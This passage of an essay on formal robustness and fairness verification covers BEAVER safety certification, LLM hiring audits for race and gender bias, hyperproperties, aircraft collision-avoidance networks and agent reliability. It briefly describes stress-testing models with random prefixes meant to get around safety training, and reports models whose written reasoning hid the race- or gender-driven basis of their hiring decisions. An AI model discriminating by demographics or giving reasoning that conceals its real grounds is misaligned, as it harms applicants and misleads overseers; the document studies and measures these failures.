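Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two programs on 50 prompts per task, with a τ of 0.9 and the same budget for each prompt. BEAVER showed more prompts to be unsafe than the rival program did in every test. On toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, for instance, it showed 47 prompts to be unsafe, and the rival showed 20. However, Wadhwa and colleagues used their own version of the rival program, and the test suited BEAVER because a prompt failed only if harm had a probability above 10%. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much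 rarer harm, which this comparison doesn't measure.

### From one prompt to many

A result for one prompt is local, but q → □p concerns every prompt where q is true. Wadhwa and colleagues define this set of prompts for each task by combining 32 or 50 requests with 100 to 200 sets of instructions per request, which gives about 4,000 to 10,000 prompts. They draw 300 at random, run BEAVER on each and count the failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for the share of failures in the whole set.

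BEAVER's limits for each prompt are certain, and only the generalization from 300 prompts to all prompts is statistical. With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the address task fail. For toxic text, the minimum is 14% for Qwen3-4B and 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

These figures are lower limits because they count undecided prompts as not having failed. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, 54 prompts failed and 104 were undecided. Since all the undecided prompts might also fail, the results are compatible with a failure rate of 14% to 58% across the whole set, so the model could be much less safe than the lower figure suggests.

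Showing that q → □p is true would require a pass at every prompt in the set, because a single failure makes it false. Even if all 300 sampled prompts had passed, up to 1.2% of the whole set could fail. BEAVER takes less than 25 minutes for 300 prompts, so it could examine 5,000 in about seven hours, but it would leave many of them undecided.

The same procedure works for rewordings of a single request. In the earlier example with five wordings, □p was true at four, so the share is 80%. This share differs from the average probability of 84.8% and from the 55% a user gets with the worst wording. A developer who reports that a model is "80% robust to rewording" should therefore say which quantity they measured.

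The choice of prompts matters at least as much. A program writes the instructions in these tests by randomly combining invented roles and additional demands from a fixed collection. A failure rate of 42% applies to instructions built from this collection, not to the requests that ordinary users send, and an attacker may think of instructions outside it.

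## A language model that screens job applicants

An employer can give a language model a job description and a CV and ask whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The model reads prose, but like the loan model, it makes a decision about a person. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a class action against Workday, whose screening software almost all of the 500 largest American companies use. The plaintiffs claim that the software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

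As in the Paris example, a state (x, y) pairs a prompt with an answer. Here the prompt x contains a job description and a CV, and the atom p is true if y invites the applicant to an interview. Two prompts are similar, and are called counterparts, if they contain the same job description and their CVs differ only in details that signal a protected attribute. The formula [C]φ is true at (x, y) if φ is true at every state that pairs x or one of its counterparts with a possible answer to that prompt.

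As in the loan model, the decision is closed, because we can prompt the model for a single word, "yes" or "no", and a simple program can then determine whether p is true. The rule of equal treatment also keeps its form. Under greedy choice on a fixed setup, it requires p → [C]p to be true everywhere. If the counterpart relation is an equivalence relation, this again means that everyone in a group of counterparts gets the same decision.

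### Gender and origin in prose

A tester can compare a female loan applicant with a male one by changing one entry in a table, but a CV has no single entry for gender. Suppose Emma Clark went to a girls' school, captained the women's rowing team at university and has a reference that begins "She was our best analyst". A male version of her CV would need a different name, school, team and pronoun, and most of these changes would alter something besides gender.

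| Signal in the CV | Change | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | Daniel | the age and social class that the name suggests |
| "She was our best analyst" | "He was our best analyst" | nothing |
| women's rowing team | men's rowing team | how impressive the captaincy seems |
| girls' school | boys' school | the school's reputation and location |

If the tester changes only the name from Emma to Daniel, the application describes a man who went to a girls' school, much like the female husbands in the census data. If she changes every sign of gender, including the school, Daniel may have a better or worse education than Emma. The loan model's strict relation, which links applicants who are identical except in their protected attributes, has no clear counterpart here because the school is both a signal of gender and a qualification.

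Most audits change only the name, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name can mix ancestry and class with broader cultural cues. A model that prefers one surname to another may be reacting to any of these. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reduces the problem by using thirty names, five for each combination of race and gender, and repeating surnames across genders within a race. It also repeats the analysis leaving out one name at a time, to check that no result depends on a single name. It has only partial evidence that the names signal the intended race and gender.

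Deleting names does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine open-weight models could identify applicants' demographics from the prose of CVs without names, and other work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested one such signal by adding a line to anonymous CVs stating that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network for technology. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models they tested favoured applicants with ties to the Black colleges.

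Colleges also differ in prestige, so this preference alone doesn't show that the models reacted to race. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a separate set of invented decisions to find a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguishes prompts about Black people from prompts about White people. When they moved the activity along that direction to a neutral midpoint, the preference for the Black colleges shrank considerably. This is good evidence that the models treated the college partly as a sign of race.

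### The requirement as a formula

If the program draws its answers at random, Emma and Daniel may get different decisions even when the model gives them the same chance of an invitation. The rule therefore has to require that the probability of an invitation vary by no more than a stated margin, say five percentage points, across all the CVs in a group.

A probabilistic □ with a single threshold cannot express this. With τ at 0.6, □p → [C]□p allows one counterpart a 99% chance and another a 61% chance, but forbids 60.5% and 59.5%. So □ needs a variable threshold. Let □₆₀p mean that a new answer invites the applicant with a probability above 60%, and likewise for other numbers. The requirement is then

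U(□₆₀p → [C]□₅₅p),

together with the same formula for every other pair of thresholds five points apart. The formulas set only lower limits, but this is enough because the relation is symmetric. If Daniel's chance were more than five points above Emma's, one of the formulas would be false at Daniel's CV.

Here [C] replaces [R], the operator for rewordings, and again neither triviality theorem applies. Small differences can still add up if the tester treats two CVs as similar only when they differ in one signal. Emma's CV contains four signals, and if each change moves the chance of an invitation by five points, Daniel's chance could differ from hers by 20 points without any single change breaking the rule. To catch this, the tester has to compare the two complete CVs directly.

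### Two CVs and 100 answers each

Suppose a tester sends each CV to the model 100 times. Emma gets 62 invitations and Daniel 51. The observed difference is 11 points, more than twice the margin, but its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or seven points. The 95% range for the true difference therefore runs from about −3 to 25 points. The model may favour Emma by a wide margin, or it may treat the two equally. To show that the difference exceeds five points, the tester would need about 520 answers for each CV, assuming the observed rates stayed the same.

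Larger groups make this harder, because the requirement covers every CV in the group. If ten counterparts each had a true chance of 60% and the model answered 100 times for each, the highest and lowest counts would typically differ by about 15. A tester who reports only the largest difference would mistake this random variation for discrimination.

If the answer is a single word and the tester can see the model's token probabilities, one run per CV gives the probability of a "yes", so sampling is unnecessary. These probabilities are often unavailable for hosted models.

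The result also depends on how the program draws tokens. A program that always picked the more likely token would invite both applicants every time if their true chances were 62% and 51%, but would always invite one and never the other if the chances were 51% and 49%, a difference well within the margin.

### What audits have found

Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest audits. For about 6,000 real job postings they constructed 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively White in one profile and distinctively Black in the other. They asked 14 models for a one-word decision on each profile and always took the most likely word. Three of the models show the range of results:

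| Model | Invitation rate, White minus Black | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 points | 3,643 (15.2%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 points | 547 (2.3%) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by slightly more than the 1.6 points by which American employers favoured them in a large field experiment. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations of models, which fits the data, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

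The last column of the table matters more for the logic than the gap in average rates, which measures only the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of unequal pair. Llama-3.1-8B invited only the Black applicant in about 2,180 pairs and only the White applicant in about 1,460, and every one of these pairs violates p → [C]p. If the two numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, but the rule would still have been false. Each of the newer models, including the four with no clear gap, treated the two applicants differently in at least 547 pairs, so none of them is globally robust to a change of name.

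Race may not have caused all these differences. Each pair compares a White name with a Black one, so the pairs don't show how often the decision would change between two White names, such as Greg and Brad. A change of that kind would also be arbitrary, but it wouldn't be racial discrimination. Rounding may also have changed a few close decisions.

#### More realistic prompts

The prompts in this audit gave only the employer, job title, location and date of the posting. Karvonen and Marks found that such details can determine whether a bias appears. They used real information technology CVs, changed the names to signal race and gender, and included one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt. With simple prompts, the four open-weight models they tested had racial gaps below 2 points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, taken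 from its careers page. With a description of Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants.

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference, which suggests that they don't explain the direction of the bias.

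Equal treatment is therefore a behaviour that can fail to be robust. Let e be true at a prompt if the average gap is below five points. For Mistral, e is true with the simple prompt and false once the employer describes itself, so e isn't robust under added context. An average gap of 11 points also implies that some CVs break a five-point margin, since the individual gaps can't all be below their average. But an average gap below five points doesn't imply that every CV stays within the margin, because differences in opposite directions may cancel out.

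Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks read its reasoning for the 63 CVs where the decision changed with the applicant's race or gender and found no mention of either. Editing the models' internal activity worked better than instructions and reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

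#### Results that disagree

Other studies have found mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews one study in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which they favoured White women. It also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and tested hiring, lending and medical triage decisions using applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

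These results conflict less than they appear to. A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown equal treatment, because it can easily miss gaps as small as most of those that Gao and colleagues measured. Even with 24,024 pairs, their gap of 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash was barely significant before correction and not significant after it.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did. Ranking changes the state as well as the question, because a rank, unlike a rating, depends on the competing CVs as well as the applicant's own. A fair comparison therefore has to keep the competitors fixed while it changes the applicant's name. Ratings also depend heavily on the model. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the faster version of ChatGPT gave an average rating of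 83.3 for a job in human resources, and the slower version gave 68.0. The gender bias the paper found was also inconsistent across models.

Medical advice raises a further difficulty because the right answer can depend on a patient's characteristics. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) compared answers to pairs of questions that differed in such characteristics and reported a bias rate of 26%, with a 95% range of 20% to 31%. Human graders judged that 91% of the answers should not have differed within a pair. For the rest, a model that always gave the same advice might be wrong for someone. The rate also isn't directly comparable with the hiring results, since free-text advice can differ in many more ways than a "yes" or "no".

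### Certifying a distribution of prompts

An audit describes the prompts it tested. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, wanted a guarantee that also covers prompts nobody has tried. Their method works in four steps:

1. Define a probability distribution over sets of prompts, where the prompts in a set differ only in the demographic group they mention.
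2. Draw sets from it at random and independently of one another, and send every prompt in each set to the model.
3. Have a program compare the answers within each set and classify the set as biased or unbiased.
4. Use the Clopper–Pearson formula to turn the number of unbiased sets into a range for the probability that a new set from the same distribution would be unbiased.

They drew 50 sets for each certificate. If all 50 are unbiased, the probability is at least 93% with 95% confidence.

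One of their tests used 250 unfinished sentences about professions, each with a version about a man and a version about a woman. The researchers also put randomly varied text in front of the sentences to try to get around the models' safety training. The table compares the results without this text to the average certified ranges with it.

| Model | Unbiased without added text | Certified range with added text |
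|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80–96% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 22–42% |

The three models look equally fair on the plain sentences, but not when the text is added. These are older models, and the bias-detection program's results matched human judgments in only 76% of cases. The program also counted refusals as unbiased, so a model that refuses to answer can get an excellent certificate.

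#### From sentences to CVs

The first step assumes that every prompt has a part that mentions the demographic group and a part that stays the same across the set. The two are easy to separate when the prompts say "the man" and "the woman", but Emma's school belongs to both parts. Chaudhary and colleagues also require an unbiased model to give the same answer when the prompt doesn't mention the group. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are legitimate before the test begins.

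The third step needs a change as well. In hiring, a program can compare two decisions without judging any prose, which avoids the bias detector's errors. But comparing one random answer per CV would not show whether two applicants have similar chances of an invitation. If Emma and Daniel each have a 50% chance, they are treated equally, but the model's answers will differ half the time. If Emma has a 10% chance and Daniel has none, the answers will agree 90% of the time, even though the difference in their chances exceeds the margin.

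Certifying the requirement with [C] and □ therefore takes two steps. For each random group of CVs, the tester determines every applicant's chance of an invitation, from token probabilities or from many answers, and records whether the group stays within five points. The tester then uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to calculate a range for the share of groups that do. Wadhwa and colleagues combined their limits for single prompts with sampling over prompts in the same way.

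#### What the certificate leaves open

A proof over all inputs would establish U(□₆₀p → [C]□₅₅p) and the formulas for the other thresholds. Fairify can prove the corresponding rule for a small loan model. A certificate based on sampled groups cannot establish these formulas, however many groups the tester draws. If 50 out of 50 groups pass, up to 7% of all groups could still fail. Lowering that limit to 0.1% with the same confidence would require about 3,700 groups to pass with no failures.

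The certificate also holds only for the distribution in the first step. A certificate based on short job descriptions does not cover prompts that include the employer's careers page, for which Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps. The certificate does not protect against an applicant who searches for a phrase that changes the decision.

Proving that a large language model is robust is far beyond current methods, because a prompt of 2,000 tokens can take about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms and existing verifiers are too imprecise for models of this size. In *Lumos*, which presents a programming language for writing such tests, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that some failures are inevitable among so many inputs, and that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantee available in practice.

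That seems right for claims about every possible CV, but an employer only has to decide about the people who apply. With 1,000 applicants and ten counterparts for each CV, 11,000 runs are enough to check p → [C]p at every actual CV, provided the program always picks the most likely word and its setup stays fixed. A person could then review every application where the decision changed. The check covers only the counterparts on the list, so someone still has to decide what those counterparts should look like, including whether Daniel's CV should name a boys' school.

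## Whether one logic can express all the cases

The rule for fair hiring says that the chances of two counterparts may differ by at most five points. Expressing it took one formula for every pair of thresholds five points apart, because Hornischer's language has no direct way to compare the model's outputs at two states. The operator □ leads from one state to the similar ones, and the formula after it is true or false there regardless of the model's output at the first state.

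### The same answer

For the digit classifier, one can get around this by listing the labels. "The label stays the same on every similar image" becomes

(p0 → □p0) ∧ (p1 → □p1) ∧ … ∧ (p9 → □p9),

which joins ten formulas. A language model that writes answers of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers. With one atom for each answer, the list would contain 10¹⁰⁰ formulas. If answers can have any length, there are infinitely many of them, and no formula is long enough.

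The problem does not arise for a single prompt. Once a tester has seen the answer a, she only has to check □pₐ. Only the global claim requires the whole list, because it covers answers nobody has seen yet.

Even then, the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ results from a poor choice of atoms. An answer stays the same exactly when the token in each position stays the same, so atoms for single tokens are enough. Numbering the tokens in binary, with 17 digits each, and using an atom for each digit reduces the number of atoms further. Each digit then needs two formulas, because it has to stay the same whether it is 1 or 0.

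| One atom for each | Atoms | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| complete answer | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| possible token in each of 20 positions | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| binary digit of the token in each position | 340 | 680 |

A computer can easily handle 680 formulas, but Hornischer wants atoms to describe behaviour in terms people understand, and "the fifth digit of the third token's number is 1" hardly does that. The trick also works only for identical text. Checking whether two answers have the same meaning can't be done token by token. A judge has to look at both answers together, whereas an atom is true or false at one state.

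One remedy is to add quantifiers, which let a formula refer to all answers at once. Let A(a) mean that the model's answer is a. Then

∀a (A(a) → □A(a))

means that whatever the answer is, it is the same at every similar state. If M(a, b) means that the answers a and b have the same meaning, the corresponding requirement is

∀a (A(a) → □∃b (A(b) ∧ M(a, b))).

The variable a carries the first answer over to the similar state, where M compares it with the new one.

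Hornischer leaves quantifiers out because his results do not need them. This is right for the first formula, since his theorems apply to A(a) for each answer separately. Whether it is right for the second depends on M. If M is an equivalence relation, each meaning counts as one behaviour and the theorems apply again. If M requires only nearly the same meaning, the answers can change gradually along a chain of similar prompts, just as the chance of a loan could rise in small steps from 0% to 100%. The requirement then no longer has the form φ → □φ, and the model does not have to treat all prompts alike to meet it.

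### Properties of pairs of runs

Computer scientists can also express such comparisons as hyperproperties, which are properties that concern several runs of a program together. "The classifier is at least 60% confident on every input" is an ordinary property because a single run can refute it, whereas refuting global robustness takes a pair of runs. *CertiFair* (2022) treats local robustness, where the label of the original image is already known, as an ordinary property and the global fairness of decisions about individuals as a hyperproperty.

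The formula U(p2 → □p2) also describes pairs of runs, but a hyperproperty can refer to both outputs directly. If f(x) is the output for x, global robustness is

for all similar x and x′, f(x) = f(x′),

however many outputs there are. The outputs can also be numbers. If P(x) is the chance of an invitation for a CV x, the hiring rule becomes |P(x) − P(x′)| ≤ 0.05 for all counterparts x and x′, which replaces the whole list of thresholds. The modal language is still more convenient for nested claims. To say that a label's robustness is itself robust, it only needs a second box, whereas the direct notation needs a third run.

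Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use hyperproperties to verify classifiers. Their definition requires that for all inputs x and x′,

if cond(x, x′) and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same label.

For robustness, the placeholder cond limits how far the two inputs may differ. For fairness, it requires them to differ in a sensitive attribute while staying close in everything else. Athavale and colleagues call this the first definition to unify global robustness and fairness for neural networks. The definition is good evidence for part of Hornischer's claim because it covers both the digit classifier and the loan model, and one program can check both.

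Like VHAGaR and Fairify, the program uses two copies of the network. It joins them into a larger network that takes x and x′ as a single input, so a property of pairs of runs becomes a property of single runs, which an existing verifier called Marabou can check. The leading verifiers could not handle the formula that classifiers use to compute confidence, which language models also use to turn scores into probabilities. Athavale and colleagues therefore enclose the formula between simpler, linear limits. If the check succeeds with these limits, it would also succeed with the exact formula. Repeating the check with different values of κ gives the lowest confidence at which the network passes.

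*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that the verifiers of 2017 could not verify global robustness, but that later ones have shown it is feasible. It is still feasible only for networks with hundreds of neurons. A logic can express a requirement for a large language model long before any program can check it.

### Datasets as states

Many requirements concern a share of cases rather than one run or a pair of runs. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, therefore uses a whole dataset as a state. Each item in the dataset consists of an input, the correct label according to an oracle, and the classifier's predicted label.

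The language has two layers. The inner layer describes single items, for example with h2 for "a person reads this image as a 2" and p2 for "the model labels it 2". The outer layer describes the dataset. P≥0.9 p2 means that at least 90% of the items satisfy p2. The symbol ⊃ restricts the dataset, so

h2 ⊃ P≥0.9 p2

means that among the images that really show a 2, the model labels at least 90% as 2. This share is the model's recall. For robustness, Kawamoto puts a box in front:

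□(h2 ⊃ P≥0.9 p2).

Kawamoto writes K, the usual symbol for knowledge, instead of □. Two datasets are similar if changing each input by at most ε can turn one into the other. The formula therefore means that recall stays at or above 90% however an attacker changes the images within that limit.

Suppose the test set consists of ten images of the digit 2. The model gets nine right, but an attacker can change the model's label on two of the nine. The first formula is true, because recall is 90%. The second is false, because recall can fall to 70%.

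#### What this gains

The formula accounts for correctness, which Hornischer's atoms cannot do. It applies to an altered image only if people still read it as a 2, so a classifier gets no credit for keeping its old label on digits like those that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

However, recall can fall even when the model misses no more 2s. Suppose the attacker can also alter three of the seven robustly recognised 2s so that people read them as 3s. Those images drop out of the count, and recall falls to four out of seven, or 57%.

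Fairness between groups can also be written as a formula. Kawamoto adds an operator that compares two parts of a dataset, such as decisions about men and decisions about women, and requires the distributions of decisions to differ by at most ε. For yes-or-no decisions, this limits the difference between the two approval rates. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B all satisfied this formula for Black and White names with ε set to 0.05.

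Writing properties in this language can also lead to new requirements. A model's precision is the share of correct labels among those it assigns, and in the example p2 ⊃ P≥0.9 h2 means that precision is at least 0.9. Kawamoto also put the box in front of this formula to express robust precision, and knew of no earlier work that had formalised it. In a car that detects pedestrians, robust recall helps avoid hitting people, and robust precision helps avoid sudden braking when nobody is there.

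#### What it loses

A formula about a whole test set does not show which individuals are affected. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, passes the group fairness test despite its many unequal pairs. Describing a single case requires a dataset that contains only that case. On a dataset with one image, □P≥1 p2 means essentially the same as □p2 at the image itself, so little expressive power is lost in principle.

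Formulas with a box are also harder to check. A program can evaluate a formula without a box by going through the dataset once, but a box requires it to consider every similar dataset. Kawamoto concedes that no program can do this in practical time unless there are only a few such datasets, and the work includes no method for testing robustness.

Theorem 1 would also be a problem here. If the images are connected, so are the datasets of a given size. Recall could then be robustly above 90% on every dataset where it is above 90% only if it were above 90% on all datasets of that size or on none. Kawamoto avoids this by making a local claim, requiring robust recall only at the actual test set.

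### Outputs that change the next input

Kawamoto explicitly leaves out properties that concern time. This does not matter for a classifier that labels separate images, but it does for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, because each turn changes the situation on which the system bases its next advice.

The original system looked up its advice in a table that covered millions of situations and took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a reduced table of over two gigabytes was too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, a lecture by Urban (2024), presents research that replaces the table with neural networks, cutting the storage by a factor of 1,000. The version in the lecture has 45 networks.

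A state consists of the positions and movements of the two aircraft, plus the previous advice. An atom might be "the system advises a left turn". The uniform □ again expresses what Urban calls local stability. Guy Katz and colleagues checked local stability in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex. For five inputs to one of the networks, they proved that small enough changes never alter the advice, and they found counterexamples at some of the larger distances.

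These results cover single steps. Suppose our aircraft will pass another in ten steps, and the two must then be at least 100 metres apart sideways. Each turn moves our aircraft 20 metres to the left or right. Its offset from the other aircraft's path is positive on the right and negative on the left. Network 1 advises a right turn if the offset is zero or more, and otherwise a left turn. Network 2 does the opposite.

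| Step | Offset with network 1 | Offset with network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m | 5 m |
| 1 | 25 m | −15 m |
| 2 | 45 m | 5 m |
| 3 | 65 m | −15 m |
| 10 | 205 m | 5 m |

Both networks change their advice at an offset of zero, so at every state, network 1's advice is robust exactly when network 2's is. No test of single-step robustness can distinguish them, even though network 1 keeps the aircraft safely apart and network 2 steers them toward each other.

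Network 1 is not globally robust either, since a tiny change in input near zero can switch its output from "right" to "left". The switch is harmless because both turns lead away from the other aircraft. Positions form a connected set, so by Theorem 1 any network that outputs both turns must switch between them somewhere.

#### Temporal operators

To express the difference, the language needs operators for later states, such as G ("at every point in the run"), which Gross and colleagues used for text, and X ("at the next step"). If c means that the aircraft are dangerously close, then □G¬c means that from every similar starting position, the aircraft never come dangerously close. At an offset of 5 metres, the formula is true with network 1 and false with network 2.

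Closed-loop verification can prove such formulas. It starts with a region of possible positions and works out every piece of advice that the network might give there. It then uses a model of how the aircraft move to find the positions that each piece of advice could lead to, and repeats the process from those. If no region along the way contains a dangerous position, every run that starts in the first region is safe. Because the computed regions usually include some positions that the aircraft cannot reach, the procedure can fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

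Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer took this approach in 2019 with networks modelled on the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. They proved the networks safe under certain limits on how the aircraft move, but under looser limits some encounters might end in a collision. The proof depends on the model of flight as well as the network. Single-step robustness needs no model of flight, so it is easier to prove but less informative.

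### A hundred steps by an agent

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model again and again and carries out the actions it writes, such as searching the web or editing a file. The result of each action becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose each step is correct with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent. The probability that all of 100 steps are correct is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

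To raise it to 0.9, each step would have to be correct with a probability of about 0.999.

Let ok mean that the latest step was correct, and write P>0.9 for "with a probability above 0.9", X for "at the next step" and G for "at every step from now on". Then P>0.9(X ok) is true throughout the run, because the next step is always very likely to be correct, but P>0.9(G ok) is false at the start, because it is not very likely that every step will be correct. Similarly, free-text answers could robustly meet each of several requirements without robustly meeting all of them together.

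Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), proves the corresponding formula for chains in which each agent's output is the next agent's input. If each agent fails independently with probability V, and no agent corrects an earlier mistake, a chain of d agents fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ. If agents can correct earlier mistakes, the formula gives only an upper limit.

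The probability that a whole run is correct depends on whether mistakes at different steps are independent. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each is correct with probability 0.99. If the agent misunderstands 1% of its tasks, gets every step of those wrong and makes no other mistakes, 99% of runs are correct. If every run instead contains exactly one mistake, equally likely at each step, no run is correct. The same accuracy on single steps is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 99%.

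Measuring whole runs is safer. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks that an agent attempts several times. GPT-4o completed about 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of completing a task on all of eight attempts was less than 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been only 0.6⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o is an old model, and these figures are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison is still useful because an average success rate does not show whether an agent will complete the same task again.

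### Separate measures for decisions and text

Maloyan's thesis is mainly about how language models react to changes in their input. It defines one measure for models that output a decision and another for models that generate text.

For decisions, Maloyan measures the share of inputs at which no allowed change alters the decision, which is how often local robustness holds. If the model makes no bad decisions on unaltered inputs and attackers stay within the allowed changes, their success rate is at most 1 minus this share. This is because a successful attack turns an acceptable decision into a bad one, which is possible only where some allowed change alters the decision. If 90% of inputs are robust, attacks succeed at most 10% of the time. If the model already makes bad decisions on 2% of unaltered inputs, the limit rises to 12%.

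The measure for text works as follows:

1. Take the model's greedy answer to the original prompt.
2. Feed this answer to the model token by token, once after the original prompt and once after an altered one.
3. At each position, compare the two probability distributions for the next token. The difference is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.
4. Average the differences over all positions, take the altered prompt with the highest average, and subtract that average from 1.

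The final score is the average of this result over all prompts. Maloyan found no limit on attacks that follows from this score and leaves open whether there is one.

Suppose the model answers a question with "Yes" and 19 further tokens of explanation. After a small change to the prompt, it almost always begins with "No", but if it is forced to begin with "Yes", it continues exactly as before. The difference is almost 1 at the first position and 0 at the other 19, so the average is about 0.05. The score for this prompt can therefore be as high as 0.95, even though the change nearly always reverses the answer. A longer explanation would bring the score even closer to 1.

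Comparing the probabilities of whole answers works better. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the change in the probability of a bad answer to √(D/2), where D measures how different the two distributions are. But D is a sum over the tokens, not an average, and it must account for every answer the model might give. An average contribution of 0.001 per token makes D equal to 0.2 for a 200-token answer, so the probability of a bad answer could change by up to 32 percentage points.

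The limit for decisions can still apply to text if a fixed procedure extracts a decision from it, for example by checking whether the answer begins with "Yes". Under greedy choice, the model and the procedure together are a classifier. Maloyan also proves that adding a fixed procedure at the end never reduces robustness, because identical texts lead to identical decisions. Since most rewordings do change the text, the decision can be much more robust than the text only if the procedure ignores differences that do not matter, so the result again depends on the oracle.

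The limit also covers only small changes. Adding a paragraph of hidden instructions is too large a change, and for such attacks Maloyan offers a curve that must be fitted to data and gives no guarantee.

### What a general theorem is worth

Hornischer's no-go theorem covers both decisions and text without a new proof, whereas Maloyan's limit for decisions does not carry over to text. This is an argument for a very general framework. The theorem assumes little about □, so we know in advance that any new definition of robustness must violate one of the four principles or be trivial.

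Hornischer also applies the theorem outside robustness. Here □φ means that we can explain why the model shows φ, and T contains the behaviours we can explain whenever they occur. Robustness holds by definition, and Factivity requires explanations to be correct. Moore-closure follows if we can also explain why we have an explanation, which Hornischer thinks we can do by pointing to that explanation. Not everything is trivial, so Countermodels must fail. Hornischer concludes that there is some explainable behaviour whose absence we cannot explain.

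The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the behaviour that causes the problem may be the more complicated φ ∨ □¬φ. The proof therefore does not show that we can never explain why a model didn't answer 2. The behaviour φ ∨ □¬φ is absent when the model does not show φ and we cannot explain why not. Nobody can explain that combination, because doing so would include explaining why the model does not show φ, which by assumption we cannot do. The theorem holds on this reading, but we learn little about explanations from it.

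Change over time is a more extreme case. Hornischer suggests that the framework could describe how using a model changes the people it assesses, as when applicants adapt to a bank's rules. A state would include the population of applicants, and the only state similar to it would be the one reached after the bank had used the model for a certain time. If each state leads to exactly one later state, "at every similar state" and "at some similar state" mean the same thing. ◇φ and □φ are then equivalent for every behaviour, including those that change completely from one state to the next. Triviality is therefore true for a reason unrelated to robustness. The language would also need a second box for small changes to an applicant's features, because the first now describes change over time.

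These examples support the opposite view, that a general logic leaves the hard part, choosing the similarity relation and the oracle, to whoever applies it. The loan model also supports this view, because the same formula, φ → □φ, was either unattainable or a sensible ban on discrimination, depending on which applicants counted as similar. Hornischer acknowledges that what counts as similar depends on the context. Liu and Lorini also had to add the applicant's features to the language, and Pichler and Tagliaferri added regions that people choose.

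Theorem 1 is more useful than this view suggests, because it requires only a chain of similar states. The same short argument rules out global robustness for brightness, income and single-word edits, so someone who knew the theorem could have predicted these problems without training a model. For example, a regulator who wants lenders to treat all applicants with nearly equal incomes alike can learn from the theorem that no income cut-off will comply, though she would need some other way to decide which differences in income ought to matter.
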